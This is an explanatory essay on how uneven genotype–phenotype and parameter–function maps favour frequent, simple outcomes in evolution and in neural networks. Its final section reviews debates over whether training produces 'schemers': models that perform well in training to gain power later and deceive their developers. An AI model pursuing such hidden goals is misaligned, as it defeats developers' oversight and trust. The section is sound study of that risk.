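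A new mutant with a 2% advantage has about a 4% chance of escaping early loss and spreading, so the common form takes hold after a little under 6,000 generations on average, usually before the rare form has appeared. If its advantage is 10%, it takes hold after about 1,300 generations. In Martin and colleagues' simulations, the common form usually took over first at every combination of advantages tried. Making the rare form fitter made little difference, because a form's fitness can't affect when it first appears.

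Schaper and Louis named this effect "the arrival of the frequent", and *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* notes that a 2008 paper had already called it "ascent of the abundant".

In the toy example, where form A arises 99 times as often as form B, B needs 99 times A's advantage for an even chance of fixing first. If A's advantage is 0.1%, B needs an advantage of about 10%. For larger advantages, this rule understates what B needs, because a variant's probability of spreading can't exceed 1. If A's advantage is 1%, each new A has a 2% chance of spreading, and each new B would need a 198% chance to match A. Even if B spread every time it appeared, A would still fix first about two times in three.

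Arrival rates stop mattering if both variants are already abundant, as in Stoltzfus's comparison with a buffet, or if the population is so large that both arise all the time. With 10 million biomorphs instead of 500, the rare form would appear more than once per generation. The population might also have moved on from the common form to the rare one if a single mutation had led from one to the other, but in the simulation none did.

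Selection can also guide a population to a very rare form if each step is an improvement. Dawkins once bred an insect-shaped biomorph, failed to record its genes, and needed a long time to find it again. Martin and colleagues chose a similar "beetle", which only four of the 46 million genotypes produce. Its shortest route from a single dot takes 13 mutations, and the chance of a particular 13 occurring in the right order is about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶. A breeder who can recognize progress doesn't have to rely on chance alone, but natural selection helps in the same way only if each intermediate form happens to be fitter than the one before.

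Evidence that uneven mutation rates affect adaptation also supports this argument about maps from genotype to form. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* points out that three mutational routes to a variant have the same effect as one route with triple the mutation rate.

### Symmetrical tiles and natural RNA

*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) applied the same reasoning to polyominoes, which are shapes made of square tiles. In the model, the genotype describes several kinds of tile and which edges stick together, and the tiles then assemble themselves. This crudely imitates how proteins join into larger complexes.

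Selection in the simulations favoured any shape of exactly 16 tiles. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, and only 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn. Those 17 made up about 30% of the evolutionary outcomes. If every shape had been equally likely, one of the 17 would have turned up about once in 770,000 runs. Selection can't explain this preference, because all the 16-tile shapes were equally fit. A symmetrical shape repeats the same few connections, so fewer parts of the genotype have to be right to produce it.

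Real protein complexes are also much more symmetrical than arrangements picked at random from the possible ones. Three arrangements account for 76.8% of the 1,778 known complexes with six parts. Johnston and colleagues conclude that biased variation is the main reason. That is plausible, but the simulation shows only that symmetry can become common without selection for it, not that this happened in proteins. Theorists made a similar inference about the stripes of the fly embryo and were wrong. Johnston and colleagues think the close numerical match between the proteins and such a simple model is probably partly chance.

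The evidence from RNA is stronger because researchers can calculate how a sequence folds and compare the result with natural RNA. About three million shapes are possible for RNA of 30 letters, and a database of natural RNA contained 17,603 of them. Shapes that random sequences folded into more often also tended to occur more often in the database, with a correlation of 0.71.

RNA of 126 letters has about 10¹² possible broad types of shape. Natural RNA had 68 of these types, and Martin and colleagues report that all 68 are among the 96 that random sequences produce most often.

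Selection still mattered, because a random sequence would rarely do the job of a natural one. But it seems to have acted on sequences whose shapes were easy to find. Dingle and colleagues cite an estimate that the frequencies of the most and least common shapes of 100-letter RNA differ by more than 50 orders of magnitude. Most of the rare shapes have probably never existed, so selection could not have eliminated them.

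Real molecules can sometimes fold in more than one way. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* examined RNA, polyominoes and a simple model of proteins, in all of which one genotype can give several forms. Some forms were still much more frequent than others. Frequencies can therefore be uneven even when genotypes don't have a single fixed outcome, although the simplicity-bias formula assumes that they do.

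### When asymmetry is useful

Ocklenburg and Mundorf (2022) replied to the polyomino paper with a comment about brains, whose left and right halves do partly different work. They suggested that asymmetry gives nervous systems a functional advantage. If so, a bias toward simple, symmetrical forms can't fully explain how bodies are built.

In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) agreed that asymmetry can be useful. They added that even protein complexes are slightly asymmetrical, partly because perfect symmetry would strain their chemical bonds. But they noted that symmetry is only one kind of simplicity. Lungs and blood vessels grow by repeating a branching rule, so a short program can describe them even when they aren't symmetrical.

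This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. A symmetrical organ counts as evidence of biased variation, and an asymmetrical one can be explained by saying that selection overcame the bias or that the organ is simple in some other way. Johnston and colleagues therefore predicted that early forms in a lineage should be simpler than later ones, and that random mutations should usually make a form simpler.

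Some evidence supports the prediction about mutations. Flowering plants have evolved simpler leaf shapes much more often than more complex ones. Experiments on mouse teeth suggest that mutations simplify a tooth more easily than they complicate it, because a more complex tooth needs coordinated changes in several developmental pathways.

Neither prediction is specific to this theory, however. If life began with simple organisms, early forms would be simpler under almost any theory. And biologists would expect random damage to a complicated process to leave something out, even without the concept of Kolmogorov complexity. A stronger test would be to predict *how much* more often one shape arises than another, as the theory can for RNA.

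### Biased compared with what?

In *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, Salazar-Ciudad objects to describing these results as developmental bias. He takes "bias" in its statistical sense, as a difference between what we observe and what we expect, so calling development biased implies that we expected bodies to vary equally in every direction. He says that nobody has ever proposed how an embryo could produce such variation.

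His example is a flat sheet of cells. The cells along one edge release a signal, and cells that receive it contract on one side, so the sheet bends most strongly near that edge. Mutations that strengthen or weaken these steps can change how much the sheet bends or how quickly the bend fades with distance. But they can't make the sheet bend more far from the edge than near it, because that would require a differently organized mechanism and probably many mutations.

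He thinks biologists should ask which variants a mechanism produces (its "variational properties") rather than what prevents the missing ones. He adds that selection could change the sizes of butterfly eyespots in opposite directions only because development could produce those combinations.

The 2025 paper *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* largely avoids this problem by defining bias through genotype counts, which compare only forms that the map produces. For example, one biomorph has 686 genotypes and another has two, and these counts don't depend on which forms anyone expected.

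The counts still depend on how genotypes are sampled, and for biomorphs that choice is partly arbitrary. Martin and colleagues limited the range of each gene so that a computer could draw every figure. If the ninth gene ran from 1 to 16 instead of 1 to 8, three quarters of the genotypes would use every gene, rather than half. The main patterns held when they allowed wider ranges.

The 2025 paper also moves closer to the question he wants biologists to ask, because it starts from an existing form x and estimates the chance that one mutation turns it into form y:

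P(x→y) ≤ 2^(−aK(y|x)+b)

K(y|x) is the extra information needed to describe y for someone who already knows x. It is small if y is simple or similar to x, so most mutations should lead to forms that are either simple or similar to the current one. In a model of ringed seals' teeth, with complexity based on the tooth's cusps, transitions became rarer as K(y|x) increased in 92% of the cases tested. In a simple protein model, this held in only about half of the cases. The random-table model, which has no simplicity bias overall, also showed the pattern in most cases, though weakly. All these tests used computer models, and similar measurements on real embryos would be more convincing.

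### A number for Goodwin and a cause for Kauffman

Goodwin couldn't say how large a region of the parameter space leads to whorls in *Acetabularia*. Researchers can now calculate how many genotypes give each form for biomorphs and short RNA. These researchers agree with the structuralists that the rules of growth or folding help explain which forms are common. They also simulate selection, so they can ask how much fitter a rare form would have to be to outcompete a common one.

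Kauffman's inference from an ensemble to an organism had a different gap. *Constructive neutral evolution* (Stoltzfus, 2012) argues that a large number of possibilities can't by itself move a population in any direction, because possibilities that haven't yet arisen can't affect evolution. Biologists such as Michael Lynch had dismissed claims about the influence of development for a similar reason. They insisted that any mechanism of evolution must work through population genetics, a requirement that biased arrival meets.

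Stoltzfus's example comes from ciliates, single-celled organisms that keep some of their genes in scrambled pieces, which they reassemble before using. Because the cell can repair the order, further scrambling may do no harm. A gene in six pieces has 23,040 possible arrangements, only one of which is unscrambled.

The population drifts towards disorder because of the mutations available at each step, not because of that total. In a gene of three pieces with one stretch flipped, one further flip would restore the original order, while four others would scramble it more. If all five are equally likely and harmless, the next change is four times as likely to increase the scrambling as to undo it.

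The counts hold only for one set of developmental rules. Griffiths objected to Goodwin that what comes naturally depends on the developmental system, and the same objection applies here. Dawkins gave later biomorphs new rules, including one for repeated body segments, and each new rule changes how many genotypes produce each form. Martin and colleagues propose letting the rules evolve along with the genes. Such simulations could show whether selection can make a useful form common by increasing the number of genotypes that produce it.

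## Which functions a neural network produces from random parameters

Researchers can vary the numbers underlying a neural network and record what they produce, as Martin and colleagues did with biomorphs. A network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and an offset, and applies a fixed curve, the activation function, to the total. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters.

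*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter–function map as the rule that matches each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes with them. A function's frequency is the chance that random parameters produce it.

### A network with two inputs

The simplest network is a perceptron, a single unit. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and no offset. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero and 0 otherwise. If the weights w₁ and w₂ are both drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero, symmetry determines how often each function appears.

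| Weights | Chance | Output for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 1/4 | 0000 | Always 0 |
| Both positive | 1/4 | 0111 | x₁ OR x₂ |
| Only w₁ positive, and larger in size | 1/8 | 0011 | Copies x₁ |
| Only w₁ positive, and smaller in size | 1/8 | 0010 | x₁ AND NOT x₂ |
| Only w₂ positive, and larger in size | 1/8 | 0101 | Copies x₂ |
| Only w₂ positive, and smaller in size | 1/8 | 0100 | x₂ AND NOT x₁ |

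Two inputs allow 16 Boolean functions, but random parameters produce only six of them, and two of those are twice as common as each of the other four. AND and XOR never appear, although both are easy to describe. Dingle and colleagues similarly found that some simple functions were rare in a perceptron with seven inputs, because a perceptron is badly suited to producing them.

With two inputs, the number of 1s in the output column is 0, 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/4. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved that for any number of inputs n, the number of 1s is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

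The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and randomizes only their signs. If we flip an input's digits wherever the weight is negative, the original weighted sum equals the combined size of the weights where the flipped input has a 1, minus the combined size of all the negative weights. The number of inputs for which the perceptron outputs 1 is therefore the number of groups of weights whose combined size exceeds that of the negative group. Each choice of signs puts the negative group at a different rank when all 2ⁿ groups are ordered by size, so each choice gives a different number of 1s.

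For example, if the weights have sizes 3 and 1, the four groups have totals of 0, 1, 3 and 4. If only the smaller weight is negative, two groups have totals larger than 1, so the output column contains two 1s.

With seven inputs there are 128 possible input patterns, and each number of 1s from 0 to 127 has a chance of 1/128. Only one function has no 1s, so that function has a chance of 1/128. A perceptron can compute seven functions with a single 1, and together they also have a chance of 1/128. For each number of 1s near 64, the same 1/128 is divided among a great many functions. If we filled in the column by tossing coins instead, the number of 1s would fall between 47 and 81 more than 99% of the time, and the column of zeros would have a chance of one in 2¹²⁸.

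The theorem holds for any distribution of weights that is symmetric about zero. However, the number of 1s is a crude measure of simplicity. For example, the column 010101… has 64 ones but a very short description. Among functions with the same number of 1s, Mingard and colleagues found a further preference for simple functions in some cases. Unlike the theorem, the strength of this preference depended on how they drew the weights.

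### Seven inputs and 2¹²⁸ functions

A perceptron can compute only a small share of the possible functions, so more flexible networks may not have the same bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested a network with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 ReLUs and one binary output. A ReLU outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A function of seven binary inputs can be written as 128 binary digits, one for each possible input, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, such functions. The team checked that the network could compute almost all of them, then drew random parameters up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

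When they ranked the functions from most to least common, the frequencies closely followed

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r)

where r is the rank. The formula gives the most common function a frequency of about 1.1% and the thousandth about 1 in 89,000. Functions with high frequencies all had low descriptional complexity, as the simplicity-bias bound predicts. Drawing the parameters from other distributions hardly changed the curve.

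Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the frequencies with which random parameters produce different functions span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can reveal only about ten of these. They get the rest by assuming that the same curve continues through all the functions nobody has sampled.

They also used the frequencies to limit how many mistakes a trained network makes on new examples. Let P be the chance that random parameters classify all m training examples correctly. If training picks among the functions that fit those examples in proportion to their frequency, its expected error ε satisfies

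−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ. They applied this to 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, sorted into two groups. For a convolutional network, a type designed for images, the formula limited the error to 13.4%, and the real error was 2.3%.

Working backwards from 13.4% gives a P of roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰. This is too small for anyone to find a suitable network by guessing, but random parameters are still far more likely to label all the images correctly than coin tosses, which have a chance of only 10⁻³⁰¹⁰.

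### Why a strong bias can still be too weak

Suppose a network learns a function from 64 of the 128 input patterns. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit those 64 examples perfectly but differ on the other 64. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better than guessing on the patterns it had not seen.

A bias toward simple functions helps only if it is strong enough to offset the much larger number of complex ones. About 2^K functions have a complexity of K bits, so if each has a frequency near 2^(−K), all the 20-bit functions together are about as likely as all the 60-bit ones. If frequency falls only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), the 60-bit functions together are about a million times as likely as the 20-bit ones, even though a single 20-bit function is about a million times as frequent as a single 60-bit one.

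Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, argue that ordinary networks generalize because their bias is close to the first case. To test this, they needed to weaken the bias and see whether performance got worse. Earlier studies had mostly used networks whose bias is hard to change, so some other property might have explained their good performance. Mingard, Rees and colleagues instead used networks of tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, because these networks can be either orderly or chaotic.

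### Order and chaos from layer to layer

Suppose each unit in a wide network has N inputs, and every weight is drawn from a bell curve with variance σ_w²/N. The network receives two nearly identical inputs. A unit's total is h for the first input and h + ε for the second, where ε is small.

The activation function φ turns this difference into about φ′(h)ε, where φ′ is the slope of the curve. A unit in the next layer receives N such differences, each multiplied by its own random weight. Their signs are random, so on average they cancel, but their squares add up. The mean squared difference in the next layer is therefore N × (σ_w²/N) × E[φ′(h)²] times what it was, where E means the average over units. The growth factor is

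χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(h)²]

As with Boolean networks, the network is orderly if χ is below 1 and chaotic if χ is above 1. Ben Poole and colleagues described this transition in 2016.

In Kauffman's networks the growth factor is 2p(1−p)K. Both formulas multiply the total strength of a unit's inputs by how readily the unit passes on a change. The calculation suits neural networks better in one respect, because each layer has its own random weights, whereas Derrida and Pomeau had to treat a Boolean network as if it got new wiring and rules at every step. The signal passes through each layer of a neural network only once, so these networks have no attractors to count.

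For tanh units without offsets, the formula gives these values:

| σ_w | χ | What happens to a small squared difference over ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | Shrinks to about 1% |
| 1 | 1 | Boundary |
| 2 | About 1.4 | Grows about 20-fold |
| 8 | About 4.5 | Grows until it is no longer small |

Tanh is steepest at zero and almost flat at both ends. Larger weights push more units onto the flat parts, so χ grows more slowly than σ_w².

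Chaos makes complex functions common because similar inputs no longer produce similar outputs. If changing one of the seven input digits often changes the output, the list of 128 outputs has little pattern to compress.

ReLU networks behave differently. A ReLU's slope is 1 for half its totals and 0 for the other half, so χ = σ_w²/2, which exceeds 1 once σ_w is above about 1.4. But without offsets, the signals grow by the same factor, so the difference between two signals stays the same relative to their size. In the 2025 experiments, the bias of ReLU networks barely changed with σ_w.

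### What chaos does to learning

Mingard and colleagues drew the parameters of a ten-layer tanh network 100 million times for values of σ_w from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1, the network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, because the frequency of each function fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions rose. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as frequent as the average function, but complex functions outnumbered them by so much that most random networks computed complex functions.

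They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starting points each, until the network got every training example right. When the target function was simple, the chaotic networks made many more mistakes than the other kind on the remaining 64 inputs, and they usually learned a function more complex than the target. When the target was very complex, both kinds did badly.

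Changing σ_w changes both how common each function is and where training starts, which is a weakness of the experiment because large starting weights might worsen the results for other reasons. Mingard and colleagues partly met this objection by predicting the results without training any networks. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs has a chance of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting m random examples, or about 1 in 850 for an error of 10% and 64 examples. They multiplied this chance, calculated for the most accurate functions at each level of complexity, by how often random parameters produce functions of that complexity. The predictions matched both the orderly and the chaotic trained networks well.

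*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports the same trend for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Larger σ_w and more layers both increased the error. Giving half of the training images wrong labels, which makes the target more complex, removed much of the orderly networks' advantage. These networks were too large for the full prediction, so the argument about them rests on their resemblance to the small ones.

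### Which networks count as typical?

Simple functions are therefore typical of only some ensembles of networks. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Hartmann and colleagues tested which design choices matter. They gave networks two inputs and random weights, then evaluated each network at every point of a grid to produce a greyscale image. They measured the image's complexity by how much fine detail it contained and how well it compressed.

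| Makes random functions simpler | Little effect | Makes random functions more complex |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Number of units per layer | Tanh, sine and other activation functions |
| Small weights | Size of the offsets | Large weights |
| Layer normalization | | More layers |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying signals together |

Layer normalization rescales the signals in a layer to a standard average and spread, so the size of the weights no longer matters. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a signal can bypass the activation functions that would otherwise distort it repeatedly. The effect of one entry in the table can also depend on another. For example, extra layers made the functions produced by tanh networks much more complex but barely changed those produced by plain ReLU networks.

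Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for simple functions. It adds up sine waves, and random parameters give every frequency the same weight, so its pictures look like television static. Gradient descent, the usual training method, can train this network, but the trained network was practically useless on new examples. This is evidence that gradient descent alone does not make every flexible network generalize.

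A bias towards simple functions isn't always an advantage. On some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, the function to learn is complex, and networks biased towards complex functions can do better.

The sampling measure matters here, as it did for genotypes. A network's designers in effect choose this measure when they decide how the weights define a function, because that choice determines which functions occupy most of the parameter space.

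Researchers have also put network designs through a kind of selection by keeping the ones that worked. For this reason, Teney and colleagues object to the idea that all nonlinear networks generalize well. They suggest that ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalization succeeded partly because they bias networks towards simple functions, although engineers usually value them for helping training run smoothly. If so, random parameters explain why a given network tends to produce simple functions, and engineers' trial and error helps explain why people use such networks.

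### Does training find functions in proportion to their frequency?

Engineers normally train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than by drawing random parameters until one set works. SGD starts from random parameters, calculates which small change to each one would reduce the error on a small batch of training examples, makes those changes, and repeats with another batch. It could in principle tend to find quite different functions from those that random parameters produce.

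Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two on MNIST, using a network that had to tell odd digits from even ones. They trained it up to a million times on the same 10,000 images, starting from new random parameters each time and stopping each run once the network labelled all the images correctly. After each run, they recorded its answers on 100 other images. Two trained networks counted as the same function if they gave the same 100 answers, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

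They also estimated how often each function would turn up if one drew random parameters and kept only those that fit the training images. Nobody can do this directly with 10,000 images, so they used the mathematical result that the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random parameters follow a Gaussian process, a known probability distribution that a computer can sample from.

SGD and random sampling agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results from both methods. Each function's frequency usually differed by less than a factor of ten between the methods, although the average function had a frequency of only 10⁻³⁰. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues also found correlations, some weaker, for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD.

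This is good evidence for the second premise of the frequency-bias argument, but only for the most frequent functions. Low-frequency functions never appeared, so the claim that training avoids them in proportion to their rarity is a conjecture, as Mingard and colleagues say. The comparison also depends on an approximation for very wide networks and on tests with at most 100 examples.

In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues trained networks with methods that never calculate a gradient, including one that draws random parameters until a set fits the training data. According to Teney and colleagues, such methods can produce well-generalizing networks as often as gradient descent does. Random guessing works only for very small training sets, though, as the figure of 10⁻⁶²⁰ for 10,000 digits shows.

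### Why they might agree

Each function that fits the training data occupies a region of parameter space, and the size of that region is the function's frequency when parameters are chosen at random. Training reaches the function from a larger set of starting points, called its basin of attraction. Mingard and colleagues argue that if the regions differ in size by dozens of orders of magnitude, the basins will probably differ in the same way, even if SGD distorts them somewhat.

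A more exact argument comes from physics. SGD uses a different batch at each step, so its path is noisy. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that if this noise were equally strong in every direction and everywhere in parameter space, SGD could sample parameters in proportion to their probability given the data. Real noise is stronger in some directions than others. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) reaches a similar result for SGD with a constant step size, which ends up moving around a solution, but only with appropriate settings.

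Both results describe where SGD ends up after running for a long time, but in the MNIST experiment, training usually stopped as soon as the network classified every training example correctly. Mingard and colleagues therefore prefer to compare training to the "arrival of the frequent", in which a population adopts the first good form it finds, though they say the analogy needs further work.

The analogy is limited because mutations arise without regard to whether they help, while each step of SGD is computed to reduce the error. In this respect SGD resembles the breeder who can steer biomorphs towards a very rare beetle, and it too can reach very rare functions when the data require them. For instance, networks can learn CIFAR-10 images with completely random labels, using only moderately more computation than with the real labels. Frequency can therefore at most explain which function training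 finds among those that fit the data.

### Where training and random sampling differ

When the bias is weak, the agreement between random sampling and training is poor, even among functions that fit the data. Mingard and colleagues repeated the MNIST comparison after randomizing 20% of the training labels. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the results from random sampling but only 24.3% of those from training. Training therefore found many functions that random parameters rarely produce. These functions were less accurate, so the average error was 13.4% for the trained networks, compared with 5.8% for random sampling.

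Training settings also matter. Mingard and colleagues trained one network on MNIST with Adam, a popular variant of SGD, and varied the batch size and the learning rate, which controls the size of each step.

| Examples per batch | Learning rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Standard | 1.13% |
| 128 | Standard | 2.20% |
| 512 | Standard | 2.67% |
| 512 | Four times standard | 2.14% |

The network and its parameter–function map were the same in every row, so the frequency of each function can't explain why the error more than doubled. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects. In their view, the map explains why the error is a few per cent when guessing would give 50%, and the training method explains differences of a percentage point or two. That explanation is reasonable for MNIST, but engineers spend much of their effort on these smaller differences.

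Other evidence suggests that SGD adds a bias of its own. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the weights of trained networks had about a tenth of the variance their calculations had assumed. When they used the measured variance, the guaranteed limit on the error rose above 50%, which is useless for choosing between two classes because random guessing is wrong only half the time. They suggest that SGD may be biased toward better solutions than random sampling would find.

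Their first comparison between training and random sampling, on the network with seven inputs, also depended on the assumed distribution of weights. Training and sampling agreed closely when this distribution was wide but much less well when it was narrow. A test of whether training finds functions "in proportion to their frequency" is therefore weaker if researchers can choose the distribution after seeing which one fits.

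The Gaussian process approximation for infinitely wide networks also leaves out feature learning. In an ordinary network, training changes the inner layers so that they respond to useful features of the data, such as the edges in an image. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that their methods are unlikely to explain how feature learning improves performance.

### How much of this applies to language models

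Large language models are transformers, which contain some of the components that Teney and colleagues tested. Layer normalization and residual connections tend to make random functions simpler. Attention, which combines information from different words, multiplies signals together and tends to make the functions more complex. In the experiments, transformers with random weights produced sequences of low complexity, and changing the design could raise or lower that complexity. Teney and colleagues also cite Micah Goldblum and colleagues, who found that language models are biased towards simple sequences before any training.

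These results support the first premise for language models, that the map from parameters to functions is uneven, but they don't test the second. The MNIST comparison required up to a million training runs of a small network, and doubling the number of test images would roughly square the number of runs needed. A large language model is far too expensive to train even a thousand times.

The definition of frequency would also need to change for language models. In the experiments on digits, a function either fitted every training example or did not. No language model predicts every next word correctly, because many words can follow the same passage. Researchers would have to decide how well a function must predict the text to count as fitting, and the frequencies would depend on that decision.

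Mingard and colleagues think simplicity plays an important part in explaining such models, but that much of the recent progress in systems like GPT-4 probably comes from inductive biases that go well beyond simplicity.

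## Counting arguments about the goals that training produces

Training data rarely determine how a network will behave in situations the data don't cover. When a network that classifies digits guesses wrong, it only mislabels a digit. Some AI safety researchers worry about a more serious case, in which a capable model behaves well during training because of a goal its developers never intended, and behaves differently when it gets the chance.

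In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a "schemer" if it understands how its developers are training it and performs well in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. One of the main reasons to expect schemers is a frequency-bias argument applied to goals.

### More goals lead to scheming

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each training episode. A model will score highly if it wants to collect coins in the episode, wants the reward itself, or wants something that nearly always accompanies the coins. These goals are all fairly specific. But a model that wants to maximize paperclips over all time could also score highly, if it reasons that doing well in training now will help it make paperclips later. The same is true of a model that wants staples, happiness, or almost anything else in the long run. In this sense, most of the possible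 high-scoring models are schemers, which do well in training to serve a long-run goal.

Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of the argument. In the strict version, training will probably produce a schemer simply because more of the high-scoring models are schemers. He doesn't rely on this version, because it assumes that SGD, the usual training method, is equally likely to pick any of the high-scoring models. Similarly, knowing that a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one tells us little about where Bob ate, because he may strongly prefer Mexican food.

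Carlsmith's "hazy" version of the counting argument holds only that many different goals lead to scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to think training avoids schemers. He admits that this is unprincipled and informal, but it is the version that persuades him. He concludes that a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers depends on some form of counting.

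He also shows how selection could overcome a huge imbalance. Suppose schemer-like goals outnumber the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to one, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals. Then 100 extra steps are enough to find a non-schemer, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. He made up the ratio for illustration. The example also needs schemers to do slightly worse in training, since a step can't separate two models that score the same.

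### The same count predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A network overfits if it gets its training examples right without learning the rule behind them. A network that learns the rule has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can give any outputs on new examples. There are therefore "more" overfitting networks, so by the same logic training should produce one.

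Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get all 992 training problems right is therefore 19,999 raised to the power 99,999,008, which has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions get nearly all the other sums wrong, but trained networks generalize to new problems.

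Networks can compute functions that fit the training examples but fail on others. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks had nearly perfect training scores but got less than 53% right on a test where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way got 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. They reject the principle altogether, along with both the strict and the hazy counting arguments, and put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

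The parody works against anyone who counts functions. It doesn't show that every other way of counting fails.

### Counting programs instead of functions

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and other defenders of the counting argument replied in the comments on Belrose and Pope's post that one should count programs or parameter settings. A simple function can be produced by many of them, because a short program leaves room for digits that do nothing, like the unused genes of a biomorph.

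Suppose a program has learned the answers to three of six yes-or-no questions. The other three can have any answers, so eight functions fit the training data. Only one of them follows the intended rule, so the program has a 12.5% chance of learning that rule if all eight are equally likely.

We can now count programs that are 10 binary digits long. If three digits are enough to state the rule, the other seven can be anything, which gives 2⁷ = 128 programs. A program can instead contain a table of answers, which takes three digits to announce and six to fill in. That leaves one digit free, so each of the eight tables that fit has two programs. One of these tables agrees with the rule, so the rule has 128 + 2 = 130 of the 144 programs that fit, or about 90%.

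This count predicts that networks generalize, which agrees with the experiments on random parameters, so the parody doesn't apply to it. But it doesn't yet show anything about schemers. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, argued that the count still favours schemers, because a program that pursues the intended goal must specify that goal exactly, while a schemer's program can take its goal from whatever digits are there.

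Whether he is right depends on what else a schemer needs. Suppose programs are 20 binary digits long and a goal takes eight, so there are 256 possible goals. One is the intended goal, and a model with any of the other 255 does well in training only by scheming. An honest program must have the intended goal in its eight goal digits but can have anything in the other twelve, so there are 4,096 honest programs. A schemer can have any of the 255 other goals, but it must use some of the other twelve digits for deception.

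| What we count | Honest | Schemers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 1 | 255 | Schemers lead 255 to 1 |
| Programs, if deception takes 4 extra digits | 4,096 | 65,280 | Schemers lead 16 to 1 |
| Programs, if deception takes 12 extra digits | 4,096 | 255 | Honest programs lead 16 to 1 |

The goals are the same in every row. The two counts of programs are about equal when deception takes eight extra digits, as many as the intended goal takes. So the disagreement is about whether specifying what its developers want requires more of a network than deceiving them does.

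Byrnes thinks deception may add little to what a powerful model must already do, because its tasks will require it to plan and to reason about other people. He grants that a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, which takes computation, but he suspects this matters very little. Carlsmith gives the extra computation more weight and finds it plausible that SGD would favour a model that avoids it, even if that model was substantially worse in other ways. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it can get away with misbehaving. Nobody has measured any of these disadvantages of scheming in a large model.

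Belrose and Pope also doubt that there is anything to count. My table gives each program a separate slot for its goal, but they argue that such a design is wasteful and that networks instead learn many habits, some of which people then describe as pursuing a goal. Belrose and Pope compare the belief in a precise inner goal to Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at moving dots.

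The frog comparison helps Belrose and Pope less than they suggest. We can explain the frog's evolution without settling exactly what it aims at, but someone who moves the frog to a tank full of drifting pellets needs to know what it will snap at. The worry about scheming concerns a similar move, from training to a setting where the model has new opportunities. Belrose and Pope themselves consider it an open question which of a model's habits will prevail in unfamiliar situations.

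### Random according to what?

The post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle.

If we pick the chord's two ends at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3. If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. Each method picks something uniformly at random, and the question has no answer until we specify how to draw the chord. According to the post, "a random goal" likewise means nothing until we specify the process that produces goals.

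A commenter objected that the choice of sampling measure hardly matters here, because under almost any measure, goals that are good for people take up a tiny share of the space unless someone builds very specific information into the measure. The post's author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet legs evolve readily under the right selection.

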